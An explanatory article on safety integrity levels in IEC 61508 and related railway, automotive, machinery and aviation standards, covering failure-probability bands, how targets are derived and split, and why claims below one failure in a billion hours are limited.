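# Very small failure probabilities in tiered safety-integrity standards

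## What do safety integrity levels measure?

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from hazards. SIL 1 is the least strict and SIL 4 the strictest. Each level sets a band of permitted failure probabilities and requirements for how engineers design, build, check and maintain the system. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998. The process, rail, machinery and car industries now have their own standards, which derive from it or take a similar approach.

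History helps explain the pairing of a number with working methods. Until the 1980s, the logic in safety systems ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers distrusted them for safety work, partly because a software fault could lie hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to make such controllers acceptable. A failure rate describes a relay that wears out much better than it describes a program with a mistake in it.

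### Safety functions and demands

A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, or holding a railway signal at red. A sensor, a controller and a final device such as the valve usually carry out the function together, and the SIL applies to that whole chain. Strictly speaking, a pressure sensor has no SIL of its own, although manufacturers sell devices with "SIL certificates".

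A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from working when it is needed. For example, a valve can stick open without anyone noticing until the pressure rises. A valve that closes unnecessarily may halt production for a day, but this does not count as a dangerous failure because the plant remains safe.

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act, and the choice of measure depends on how often demands occur. A low-demand function faces fewer than one demand a year on average, while a high-demand function faces one or more. A continuous function operates as part of normal running, like the control that keeps a machine's speed within safe limits.

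For low-demand functions the measure is PFD, the probability, averaged over time, that the function fails when demanded. If a single valve develops hidden dangerous failures at a constant rate λ, and only a periodic test reveals them, the probability that it has already failed at time t after a test is about λt. The average over a test interval of length T is therefore about λT/2. With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year (8,760 hours), PFD is roughly 4.4 × 10⁻³. Testing twice a year halves it, so PFD depends on the maintenance schedule as well as on the hardware.

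For high-demand and continuous functions the measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 gives each level one band for each measure:

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous), per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ ≤ PFD < 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ ≤ PFD < 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ ≤ PFD < 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² ≤ PFD < 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁵ |

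Every band is a factor of ten wide, and the strictest has a lower limit of 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. In their lecture slides *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain that SIL 2 requires a low-demand function to fail less than once in 100 demands, and a high-demand function less than once in 100 years, rounding a year to 10,000 hours. They list SIL 1 and SIL 2 as typical for process shutdown functions, SIL 3 for last-in-line protection such as isolating an oil well, and SIL 4 for critical functions in railway signalling.

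The two columns nearly agree at the boundary between low and high demand. A function with a PFD of 10⁻⁴ and exactly one demand a year allows 10⁻⁴ hazardous events a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is roughly the upper edge of the SIL 4 band in the other column. Away from that boundary, the columns measure different things, and neither is a failure rate per output.

### How a plant arrives at a level

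Analysts set the safety integrity level by estimating how often the hazardous event would happen without the safety function and comparing that with the rate the plant's owner or regulator will tolerate.

Lundteigen works through a tank in a process plant. Without protection, its pressure rises above the design limit once every 5 years. The tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction is the ratio of the two:

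(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

If one safety function has to supply all of the risk reduction, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be no higher than 1 in 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, which lies in the SIL 3 band.

The plant can also divide the risk reduction between two protections. A safety function with a PFD of 10⁻² and a mechanical relief valve that fails on 5 × 10⁻² of demands together give 10⁻² × 5 × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the same result. The electronic function now needs only SIL 2. (A PFD of exactly 10⁻² is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level in such cases.) The multiplication is valid only if the two protections fail independently. If the same blocked pipe disables both, the true probability of failure is far higher than 5 × 10⁻⁴. Lundteigen also points out that the calculation includes no margin for uncertainty.

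A real tank can overpressure in more than one way. In a common method called layers of protection analysis, analysts list each trigger in its own row of a table, multiply its frequency by the failure probabilities of the protections that apply to it, and add up the rows. In Lundteigen's example, the existing protections reduce the frequency of overpressure to once in 833 years, but the target is once in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a PFD of 0.05, which is only SIL 1, reduces it to once in 16,667 years.

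All of this depends on the tolerable rate, which authorities, companies or society at large have to choose because no calculation supplies it. The offshore oil and gas industry often uses a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year for the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape ways, and typically sets a limit ten times stricter for each event that could cause such a loss. Lundteigen acknowledges that any such threshold implies accepting some deaths or injuries, however rare.

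### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure comes from the physical degradation of a component, such as a corroded contact or a dried-out capacitor. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a large population of the same part fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in calculations. They cannot eliminate these failures, because all electronic systems eventually fail (Texas Instruments, 2020).

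A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. If the specification for the tank sets the trip pressure too high, every controller that follows it will fail to act each time the pressure passes the real limit, even on the first day of service, when nothing has worn out. A second identical controller does not help, because it contains the same mistake. One can still ask how often the triggering conditions arise, but the answer depends on the plant and its surroundings as much as on the controller, and it will not be in a component handbook.

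Lundteigen and Rausand write that PFD and PFH "mainly" cover hardware, and they present the table of bands as applying to random hardware failures. Lundteigen's later text allows that the two measures include systematic failures to a certain extent, presumably because field records of failed devices do not separate the causes cleanly. On either account, a calculated PFH leaves out much of what can go wrong in a system that runs on software.

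The rest of the level deals with that remainder. To claim a SIL, designers have to satisfy requirements on hardware, on software and on systematic failures generally, and the level they can claim is limited by the weakest of the three. The requirements on systematic failures are mostly about how people work. Project management and step-by-step documentation are mandatory at every level, but the standard expects them to have low effectiveness at SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Designers must also use at least one technique from a list that includes inspections, checklists, simulation and formal methods, which express the specification and implementation in mathematics. The standard makes no recommendation about formal methods at SIL 1 and recommends them from SIL 2 upwards.

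Even for hardware, IEC 61508 requires more than a low calculated PFD. It also sets a minimum fault tolerance, the number of dangerous hardware faults that a part of the system must survive. On one of the two permitted routes, which relies on field experience, that minimum is one fault for SIL 3 and two for SIL 4, whatever the calculated PFD. Optimistic failure rates make the calculated PFD too low, and Lundteigen compares these constraints to brake pads because they stop engineers from using such a figure to justify too simple a design.

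The prescribed work is meant to make systematic failures negligible compared with random ones. That aim is reasonable, but PFD and PFH cannot show whether a project has achieved it. A PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for a function that depends on software therefore combines a calculation about hardware with an assumption that careful development has dealt with nearly everything else.

### What a band hides

Two functions with PFH values of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ are both rated SIL 4, although the second fails dangerously nine times as often, about once in 11,500 years of continuous running compared with once in 104,000. A third function at 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ is rated SIL 3, although its failure rate is practically the same as the second's.

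The tank's safety function needed a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ or better. If the designer is told only "SIL 3", a function with a PFD of 9 × 10⁻⁴ meets the specification, but the tank then overpressures about once in 5,600 years instead of the once in 10,000 that the owner had agreed to. Specifying the required PFD along with the level avoids this problem.

One reasonable defence of wide bands is that the calculations are not very precise. Lundteigen lists uncertainty in the failure data, in the models and in the assumptions about how well tests and diagnostics work. ISO's *Safety of machinery* includes a note, in a part on calculating PFH, that different estimation methods can give different PFH values. The difference between 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ may well mean nothing. A ninefold difference is harder to dismiss without knowing how uncertain the two estimates are, and the label "SIL 4" doesn't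 show that uncertainty.

Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish three kinds of SIL. The required SIL comes from the risk analysis. The claimed SIL is what designers predict from analyses and tests before installation. The achieved SIL is based on operating experience and failure reports. A function with a required and claimed SIL of 3 can have an achieved SIL of 2 after some years of sticking valves.

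### Levels in cars, machines and aircraft

Other industries also sort safety work into levels but attach numbers to them differently. Carmakers use the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) of ISO 26262, which run from A to D. They set the level by judging how severe an injury could be, how much of the time a vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how well a typical driver could still avoid harm. Loss of braking on all wheels is a standard example of ASIL D. Machine builders can use either SILs or the performance levels (PL) of ISO 13849, which run from a to e. In aviation, design assurance levels (DAL) run from E up to A and set how rigorous development work must be.

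| Scheme | Number attached to the level? | Values | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive: ASIL A to D | For B, C and D | B and C: at most 10⁻⁷; D: at most 10⁻⁸ | Average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime, random hardware failures only |
| Machinery: PL a to e | For every level | a: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴; b: 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵; c: 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶; d: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶; e: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
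| Aviation: DAL E to A | No; the numbers belong to the severity of the failure | Major: about 10⁻⁵ or less; hazardous: about 10⁻⁷ or less; catastrophic: about 10⁻⁹ or less | Average probability per flight hour |

Texas Instruments lists the automotive values as 100 and 10 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) describes the average over the operational lifetime as a metric that reliability engineers had not commonly used before. ASIL B and ASIL C share a target, so they differ in the other hardware metrics and in the development work. The chip maker Infineon describes two alternative ways to comply with the 2018 edition, which are to compare a calculated rate with the target or to evaluate each possible cause of a safety violation separately.

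The machinery scheme is the closest to IEC 61508. According to Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026), PL b and PL c split the SIL 1 band, PL d matches SIL 2, and PL e matches SIL 3. PL a lies below SIL 1, and no performance level corresponds to SIL 4. There is no PFD column because both machinery standards assume high-demand or continuous use.

In aviation, failure probability and development rigour are separate requirements. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, bases both on the severity of a failure's effects, but the level of rigour does not represent a failure rate. The guidance lets applicants rely on disciplined development to limit errors in complex, integrated systems because testing them exhaustively may be impossible. Showing a small enough probability is also not sufficient, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition,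 however improbable that failure is.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ is the lower edge of the strictest band in IEC 61508, but in aviation it is the upper limit for the worst class of failure, which has no lower edge. The FAA applies this limit with slight flexibility, accepting that a value within a factor of three can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

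## Why do the bands stop at one failure in a billion hours?

Aviation guidance and IEC 61508 both use the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but for different reasons. Aviation regulators worked backwards from an accident rate they were willing to accept and concluded that no single type of catastrophic failure needed to be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The IEC committee chose the figure as the lowest failure rate that complex electronic systems could achieve. Software adds a difficulty, because a program might be that reliable without anyone being able to show it.

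The reason for the limit determines when it should change. A limit based on acceptable risk should change when exposure to the risk changes, one based on engineering should change when engineering improves, and one based on missing evidence should change when someone finds a better way to gather it.

### The aviation calculation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the arithmetic in its own guidance on system safety in large airplanes. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the airplane's systems accounted for about a tenth of those accidents, so system failures caused roughly

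10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷

serious accidents per flight hour. The regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse, and they made 10⁻⁷ the target for all system failures together.

A designer can't check one system against that target, because the total depends on every other system in the airplane. The regulators therefore assumed that an airplane has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

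10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

They described this assumption as arbitrary, and Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, repeated the derivation with that word still in it.

The accident rate and the share due to systems were observed values, rounded to powers of ten. Requiring new airplanes to be no worse than old ones was a policy choice. The regulators assumed a hundred failure conditions and an equal split for convenience, and the result depends heavily on both assumptions. If they had assumed a thousand conditions, the limit for each would have been 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Because the rule applies to each condition separately, an airplane with a thousand conditions, all exactly at 10⁻⁹, would comply even though its combined rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target.

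The FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982 to ensure that the growing number of safety-critical systems did not make catastrophic accidents more likely. The legal requirement is qualitative. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The FAA's underlying aim covers every transport airplane under the rule, but the agency approves one type at a time, so each manufacturer is responsible only for its own fleet.

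If a type has 1,000 airplanes and each flies 100,000 hours in its life, the fleet accumulates 10⁸ hours. A failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would then occur 0.1 times on average, or in about one such fleet in ten, which fits "not anticipated" reasonably well. In a fleet ten times larger, the average is one occurrence, and the description no longer fits. The FAA treats its figures as guidelines, and it generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable, because both the data and the methods are too uncertain.

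This derivation does not depend on what engineers can build. If its assumptions hold, meeting the risk target does not require a lower failure rate.

### The limit in IEC 61508

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of IEC 61508, treats the lower edge of each SIL 4 band as the smallest value anyone may claim for a safety function performed by a single electronic system. According to a note in the introduction, these limits represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can achieve "at the present time".

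According to the same note, designers may be able to do better with non-complex systems, presumably something like a simple relay circuit. But it gives no lower figure for them, and the table has no band for one. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, takes a similar but more strictly worded note in the first edition to mean that nobody may claim less than 10⁻⁹ in any circumstances.

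A "single" system can contain several redundant channels. For example, three controllers that vote on whether to close a valve can count as one system, and the limit then applies to all three together. The limit does not cover a separate protection, such as the tank's relief valve.

It is unclear how the committee could know what complex systems achieve. According to the standard's introduction, nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, but designers may treat the target as achieved once they have met all the standard's requirements. The floor for programmable systems therefore looks more like a judgement about how far to trust good practice than a measured limit on performance.

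Acceptable risk can't explain the IEC floor, because some applications need smaller numbers. Ladkin gives the example of air traffic control, which he takes from the safety engineer Derek Fowler. It has around a hundred independent subsystems. If each one just reaches the limit, their combined rate of dangerous failure is

100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

but a typical target for air traffic control as a whole is 10⁻⁸ or lower. This is a pessimistic sum, since it treats a dangerous failure of any subsystem as a failure of the whole. Cars raise a similar problem. Ladkin estimates that all the copies of a critical electronic component may together run for 10¹⁰ hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, that means about ten dangerous failures. A manufacturer who would accept only one needs 10⁻¹⁰, and the SIL table has no way to express it.

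Other functions don't need SIL 4. British trains have a handle that the driver must hold down, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go. Ladkin estimates that this happens less than once a year across the whole railway. At SIL 4, the device would fail to stop a train less than once in 10,000 years. He considers that unnecessarily strict and would accept SIL 2 or SIL 3.

Ladkin is right that the car manufacturer has a legitimate use for a figure of 10⁻¹⁰. But that does not make the figure any easier to demonstrate, and he is at least as sceptical as the IEC committee that anyone could do so.

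### Tighter limits for software

DO-178B, the aviation industry's 1992 guidelines for airborne software, sets no permitted failure rate. Its committee tried to develop numerical requirements for the probability that errors remain after verification, but left them out because it concluded that the available methods did not give trustworthy enough results.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, quotes the committee's explanation and criticizes the result. Flight controls depend on software and may need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a reader of DO-178B can only assume that the recommended practices are good enough to achieve it. Littlewood agrees that good practice is necessary but knows of no evidence that it is sufficient. Few records link a way of developing software to how often the finished product fails in service. Even good records would give only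 an average, and a new program could be much better or worse.

His objection seems to apply more strongly to IEC 61508. DO-178B doesn't assign software a failure rate, whereas IEC 61508 lets a developer claim one by complying with the standard.

At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, assessors did estimate a failure probability for software. The reactor's primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the original requirement was a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻⁴. The evidence covered the development process, extensive testing and a very large static analysis, which examines code without running it. However, some of the more complex code could not be analysed this way, and the tests were not statistically representative of the demands the system would face in operation. The expert consensus was that the evidence supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A re-examination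 of the safety case for the wider plant then found that 10⁻³ was small enough.

That figure, 10⁻³ per demand, is a hundred times higher than the IEC floor of 10⁻⁵ and lies at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. It was a judgement about one system at one plant, not a general limit for nuclear software. The assessors stopped at 10⁻³ because of the evidence they had. If the plant had needed 10⁻⁴, the operator would have had to find better evidence or add other protection.

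Sizewell B also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup, and Littlewood describes how an arrangement of this kind could support a smaller number. Suppose that assessors accept a PFD of 10⁻⁴ for the software and a probability of 10⁻² that the backup is anything less than perfect. If the backup's imperfection and the software's failure are independent, the probability that both systems fail on a demand is at most

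10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

This is below the IEC limit for a single system, although neither of the two claims is extreme. The calculation is cautious in assuming that an imperfect backup fails on every demand that defeats the software. But it is still only as good as the independence assumption and the 10⁻² figure. That figure would probably have to come from a mathematical proof of the backup's design and an estimate of how likely the proof is to be wrong.

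### Building it and showing it

Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before a system enters service. Some systems have turned out to be extremely reliable, and he accepts that the safety records of recent civil aircraft bear out the claims their makers made in advance. He argues only that nobody had strong enough evidence for those claims when they were made.

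There is also some reason to doubt that developers routinely reach 10⁻⁹. According to Ladkin's 2005 opinion piece on safety-critical software, *Taking Software Seriously*, good practice at the time left somewhat less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code, and the best documented projects left about one per 25,000. A program the size of Sizewell B's would contain up to a hundred defects at the first rate, or about four at the second.

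The number of faults does not determine the failure rate, because some faults almost never cause a failure. Edward Adams of IBM estimated how often individual faults in the company's software would cause failures, and Littlewood reproduces his results. About a third of the faults belonged to the rarest class, in which each fault would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If the resulting failures were dangerous, a single fault of this kind would put the failure rate of a continuously running function above the SIL 4 band.

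Adams's data suggest that one or two faults, each far too rare for testing to find, can keep a program from achieving 10⁻⁹. They don't prove that 10⁻⁹ is unachievable, because he studied large commercial systems from the 1970s, and developers of safety software write smaller programs and work more carefully. Many faults would also cause failures that are not dangerous.

Ladkin concludes that the industry should give up claims of this kind. He values rigorous mathematical methods because they can eliminate whole classes of errors, but he does not believe that even they can support the dangerous failure rates that the strictest standards require. He argues that statistical testing cannot establish rates much below one failure in 100,000 hours, which is the upper edge of SIL 1. If he is right, the IEC table already allows claims for software that are several bands too strong, and this is a bigger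 problem than its floor preventing engineers from claiming 10⁻¹⁰.

### The third edition

The IEC is preparing a third edition of the standard, and the draft keeps both lower limits. iTeh's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) previews the draft of part 1, which the IEC circulated for a vote in February 2025. The draft still allows for the possibility that non-complex systems may do better, and it still includes the phrase "at the present time", fifteen years after the second edition. The committee may have concluded that complex systems have not improved enough to justify a lower limit, or it may not have reconsidered the question, since the limit is absent from the draft's list of significant changes.

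The final text could still differ from the draft. DPS's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue entry from Albania's standards body, dates the final-draft stage of part 2, which covers the requirements for the systems themselves, to 29 May 2026. Genorma's catalogue entry, also titled *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, lists 13 November 2026 as the date voting on part 2 closes. If that date holds, the 2010 edition of part 2 is still current in October 2026. For part 1, iTeh lists a publication date of 7 September 2026 but marks the document as unpublished, so the date may only have been a plan.

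## What happens to a probability below the lowest band?

A probability below the lowest band can be a requirement or a calculated result. A risk analysis might show that a safety function must fail dangerously no more than 10⁻¹¹ times per hour, a hundredth of the band's lower limit. The risk stays too high until someone meets that requirement. Or an engineer might calculate 10⁻¹¹ for a function that only needed 10⁻⁸. That result is usually welcome, but someone has to decide how far to trust it and how to record it.

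### Redesigning the plant or sharing the risk reduction

According to Lundteigen, when a risk analysis gives a low-demand function a PFD target below 10⁻⁵, engineers working to IEC 61508 assume that the target is unrealistic and redesign. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as well, because they doubt that anyone can build and operate a function at that level. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guide for the railway industry, states that in most other industries, the owner of a process that needs SIL 4 protection should make the process less dangerous or abandon it.

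The tank from the earlier example overpressures once every 5 years without protection. Suppose that its owner will tolerate this only once in 10 million years, instead of once in 10,000. The required risk reduction becomes

(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000,000) = 2,000,000

and a single safety function would need a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁷, twenty times smaller than the floor. A redesign can reduce the number of demands instead. If a stronger tank or a weaker pump made overpressure twenty times rarer, at once in 100 years, a PFD of 10⁻⁵ would be enough.

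That is still at the very edge of SIL 4, so the owner would probably prefer to split the risk reduction among several protections. *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* (Fowler and Graebner, 2023) points out that the standard lets a safety-related system achieve the necessary integrity on its own or together with other systems and measures. On the original tank, a safety function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a separate relief system that fails on 10⁻³ of demands would together reach 5 × 10⁻⁷, although neither figure is stricter than SIL 3.

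The smaller the target, the more this depends on the two protections being independent. Suppose that one demand in 100,000 coincides with a frost that freezes both of them. The combined probability of failure is then about

10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.05 × 10⁻⁵

which is 21 times the target. To keep such causes from mattering, the owner would have to limit them to something like one demand in ten million. With one demand every five years, no plant's records could ever show that.

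Sharing also works for functions that operate continuously. If nothing stands behind such a function, its PFH can be no higher than the tolerable rate of the hazardous event. NTNU, Lundteigen's university, describes how analysts can take later protections into account: they treat the function's failure as the trigger and multiply its rate by the probability that the later protection fails. Ladkin's car manufacturer, who needed 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, might add a mechanical backup that fails on 2% of demands. The electronic function would then need

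10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

which is within the SIL 4 band.

A lower failure probability can't compensate for a protection that does too little even when it works. Fowler and Graebner argue that analysts should first check how much risk a protection would remove if it never failed. If the relief valve is too small for one overpressure event in a thousand, the tank will burst in that event even if the valve opens. Reducing the valve's failure probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ would make almost no difference to the risk of a burst.

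### Dividing a railway target

Many railway signalling functions are SIL 4 because, according to Lundteigen, few other systems can take over part of the risk reduction. Abbott Risk Consulting adds that a process plant usually has a separate protection system that monitors the equipment, whereas railway systems often combine control and protection.

Railway engineers therefore keep the small number and divide it. They start with a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest rate of a hazard that the safety analysis accepts. If several functions could cause the hazard by failing, each gets a share of the THR, and the engineers look up the SIL for that share. *Railway applications* (2001), a report from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, describes a further step in which engineers divide each subsystem's rate among its pieces of equipment without changing the SIL.

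Suppose a function is allowed to fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour and consists of 20 circuit boards, any of which can make it fail. If the boards share this allowance equally, each gets 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the lowest band only because there are so many boards. Demanding a stricter development process for each board than for the whole function would make little sense, and nobody should describe the boards as "SIL 5".

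Engineers can also combine functions, but the guidance gives them much less credit than multiplying their failure probabilities would. In Abbott Risk Consulting's table of generally accepted combinations, two SIL 3 functions can support one SIL 4 function if they are physically separate, use different design principles and feed into a SIL 4 device that combines their outputs. Two SIL 2 functions can support only SIL 3. Engineers may not apply the table repeatedly to build a SIL 4 system out of many SIL 1 parts.

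The requirements for European train control include an example that seems more generous than Abbott Risk Consulting's table. In it, a train reports its own length with SIL 4 quality using two sources, one for the length and another confirming that the train is still in one piece. Each source needs only SIL 2, provided that they are fully independent. The credit for combining functions is therefore at least partly a matter of convention.

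### Targets below 10⁻⁹ in European train control

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers how fast and how far they may go, and applies the brakes if they exceed those limits. Its numerical safety targets come from UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), known as SUBSET-091. UNISIG is a group of signalling manufacturers that includes Alstom, Siemens and Thales.

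The main hazard is that a train exceeds the safe speed or distance given to ETCS. UNISIG allows 10⁻⁹ occurrences per hour for the equipment on the train and another 10⁻⁹ for the trackside equipment that the train passes during a representative one-hour journey. Both figures lie exactly on the floor, so any division of them produces targets below it. UNISIG divides the total into three equal shares:

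| Part of the system | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour |
|---|---|
| On-board functions | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Trackside functions | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Transmission between train and track | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |

Half of the transmission share belongs to the on-board equipment and half to the trackside equipment, which brings each side back to 10⁻⁹.

For rates below 10⁻⁹, UNISIG requires "a SIL 4 process", since there is no stricter one. The supplier must also show that the equipment meets the required rate. For the on-board equipment's share of that rate, this proof must cover possible failures including 36 in the central computer and 5 in the equipment that measures speed and distance.

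If UNISIG had asked only for SIL 4, each of the three parts could have had a rate just under 10⁻⁸ per hour, for a total almost fifteen times the intended 2 × 10⁻⁹. When a requirement names a level without a rate, Abbott Risk Consulting recommends that the supplier demonstrate the lowest value in the band, which for SIL 4 is 10⁻⁹. Even then, the three parts could total 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is 50% more than UNISIG allows.

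Some of UNISIG's targets are much smaller. The transmission equipment may let through no more than 10⁻¹¹ corrupted messages per hour. This limit applies separately to the radio link and to balises, the transponders between the rails that send data to passing trains.

A target of 10⁻¹¹ is more believable here than it would be for a whole signalling computer, because a safety code protects the messages. The sender calculates some check bits from the content of each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the bits don't match. If interference scrambles a message completely at random, the chance that n check bits still match is about 2⁻ⁿ. With 40 check bits and ten scrambled messages an hour, the rate of undetected corruption would be

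10 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹² per hour

which just meets the target. (These are illustrative numbers, not the actual design of ETCS.) The calculation counts bit patterns, so it doesn't need millions of years of failure records. It does assume that errors are random and that the receiver performs the check correctly. UNISIG puts failures of the trusted equipment, which the code does not protect against, under the much larger target of 0.67 × 10⁻⁹. It also excludes deliberate attacks on the radio link from the numerical targets, because nobody can estimate how often they will happen.

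UNISIG allows much higher rates for failures that are less likely to endanger the train. The on-board equipment may fail to detect a group of balises up to 10⁻⁷ times per hour, presumably because the locations of most groups are announced in advance and the equipment can react if one doesn't appear. The analysis assumes that only 1 in 1,000 groups on high-speed lines and 4 in 1,000 on conventional lines are unannounced. A railway that uses many more unannounced groups would need a special analysis and perhaps additional protection outside ETCS, even if all the equipment met its targets.

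Four safety integrity levels could not express the differences between the targets in UNISIG's document, which range from 2 × 10⁻² per hour for a false "start" command from the driver's display to 10⁻¹¹ per hour for a corrupted message.

### The 2026 edition of the railway standard

UNISIG's requirements follow the format of EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics. The standard has a mandatory annex on safety integrity levels. A new edition came out in May 2026. The British version, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), replaces the 2018 edition, which BSI will withdraw on 31 May 2029.

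The list of significant changes covers testing, software tools, cybersecurity, electrical insulation and the lowest category of safety function. SIL allocation is not on the list, so the approach to very small targets has probably not changed much.

CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), which includes the 2024 draft of the new edition, uses "basic integrity" for safety-related functions less demanding than SIL 1, those with a tolerable failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or higher. The railway scheme has no name for functions more demanding than SIL 4.

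### Calculated results below the floor

Very small results are easy to produce. Take two identical channels, either of which can stop a machine, and suppose that each fails dangerously 10⁻⁶ times per hour, a SIL 1 figure. If maintenance staff find and repair every fault within 10 hours, both channels are out of action together only when the second fails during those 10 hours. Either channel can fail first, so the rate for the pair is

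2 × 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻⁶ × 10) = 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

This is one-fiftieth of the floor. But if only 1% of the failures disable both channels at once, for instance because of a power surge, these shared failures occur 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The total is then about 500 times the first result and falls in the SIL 3 band.

Simple components can also have tiny calculated failure rates. Omron's *Reliability Data for Safety of Machinery Safety Components* (2026) lists emergency-stop switches with a B10D of 100,000, meaning 10% of the switches will have failed dangerously after 100,000 operations. Machine designers convert this into a mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) by dividing B10D by a tenth of the number of operations per year. A switch pressed every day has an MTTFD of about 2,700 years, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If it is pressed only once a year, the MTTFD is a million years and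 the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The second figure is hard to take literally. The formula includes only wear from use, but a switch that nobody touches for a year can still corrode or fill with dirt.

Under IEC 61508, a complex electronic system with a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ keeps the SIL 4 label, and the claim limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies. This prevents anyone from relying on the lower calculated rate, but a system that does achieve that rate gets no credit for it.

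Another approach is to cap the inputs to the calculation. For machinery, ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) relates a system's architecture to the MTTFD of each channel, to how well the system detects its own faults and to failures with a common cause. It limits the MTTFD that a designer may use. If the cap were 1,000 years, the switch that someone presses once a year would count as failing 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a thousand times more often than the formula gives. A designer could not use a very optimistic component figure to avoid adding a second channel, but an excellent component would get no more credit than a good one.

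Designers can also exclude a fault, which means arguing that it cannot realistically happen and leaving it out of the calculation. For example, they might argue that a thick metal lever in a position switch will not break under the forces it meets. The calculation then treats that fault as having a rate of zero, which is below the lowest band. Nobody has measured this rate, so it is only as reliable as the argument for excluding the fault.

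Applying the same treatment to a whole device is much riskier because it removes every fault at once. DGUV, the German accident insurance association, publishes a guide to SISTEMA, a program for machinery safety calculations. It revised the guide because the edition of ISO 13849-1 then in force did not provide for treating entire emergency-stop devices this way.

A manufacturer can instead print the PFH beside the level. Omron's product list has separate columns for SIL, PFH and performance level, so a reader can tell apart two products with the same level. For emergency-stop switches, the list leaves all three columns empty and gives only B10D, which is sensible because the switches' failure rate depends on how often operators use them. Printing the PFH matters even more in machinery than under IEC 61508, because the band for the strictest performance level already ends at 10⁻⁸ per hour.

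### Why a tiny hardware rate does not earn SIL 4

A calculated PFH of 10⁻¹² may be correct for random hardware failures and still not be enough for SIL 4, because the level also depends on fault tolerance and on the measures taken against systematic failures. ISO's 2026 method for calculating PFH in machinery excludes software entirely.

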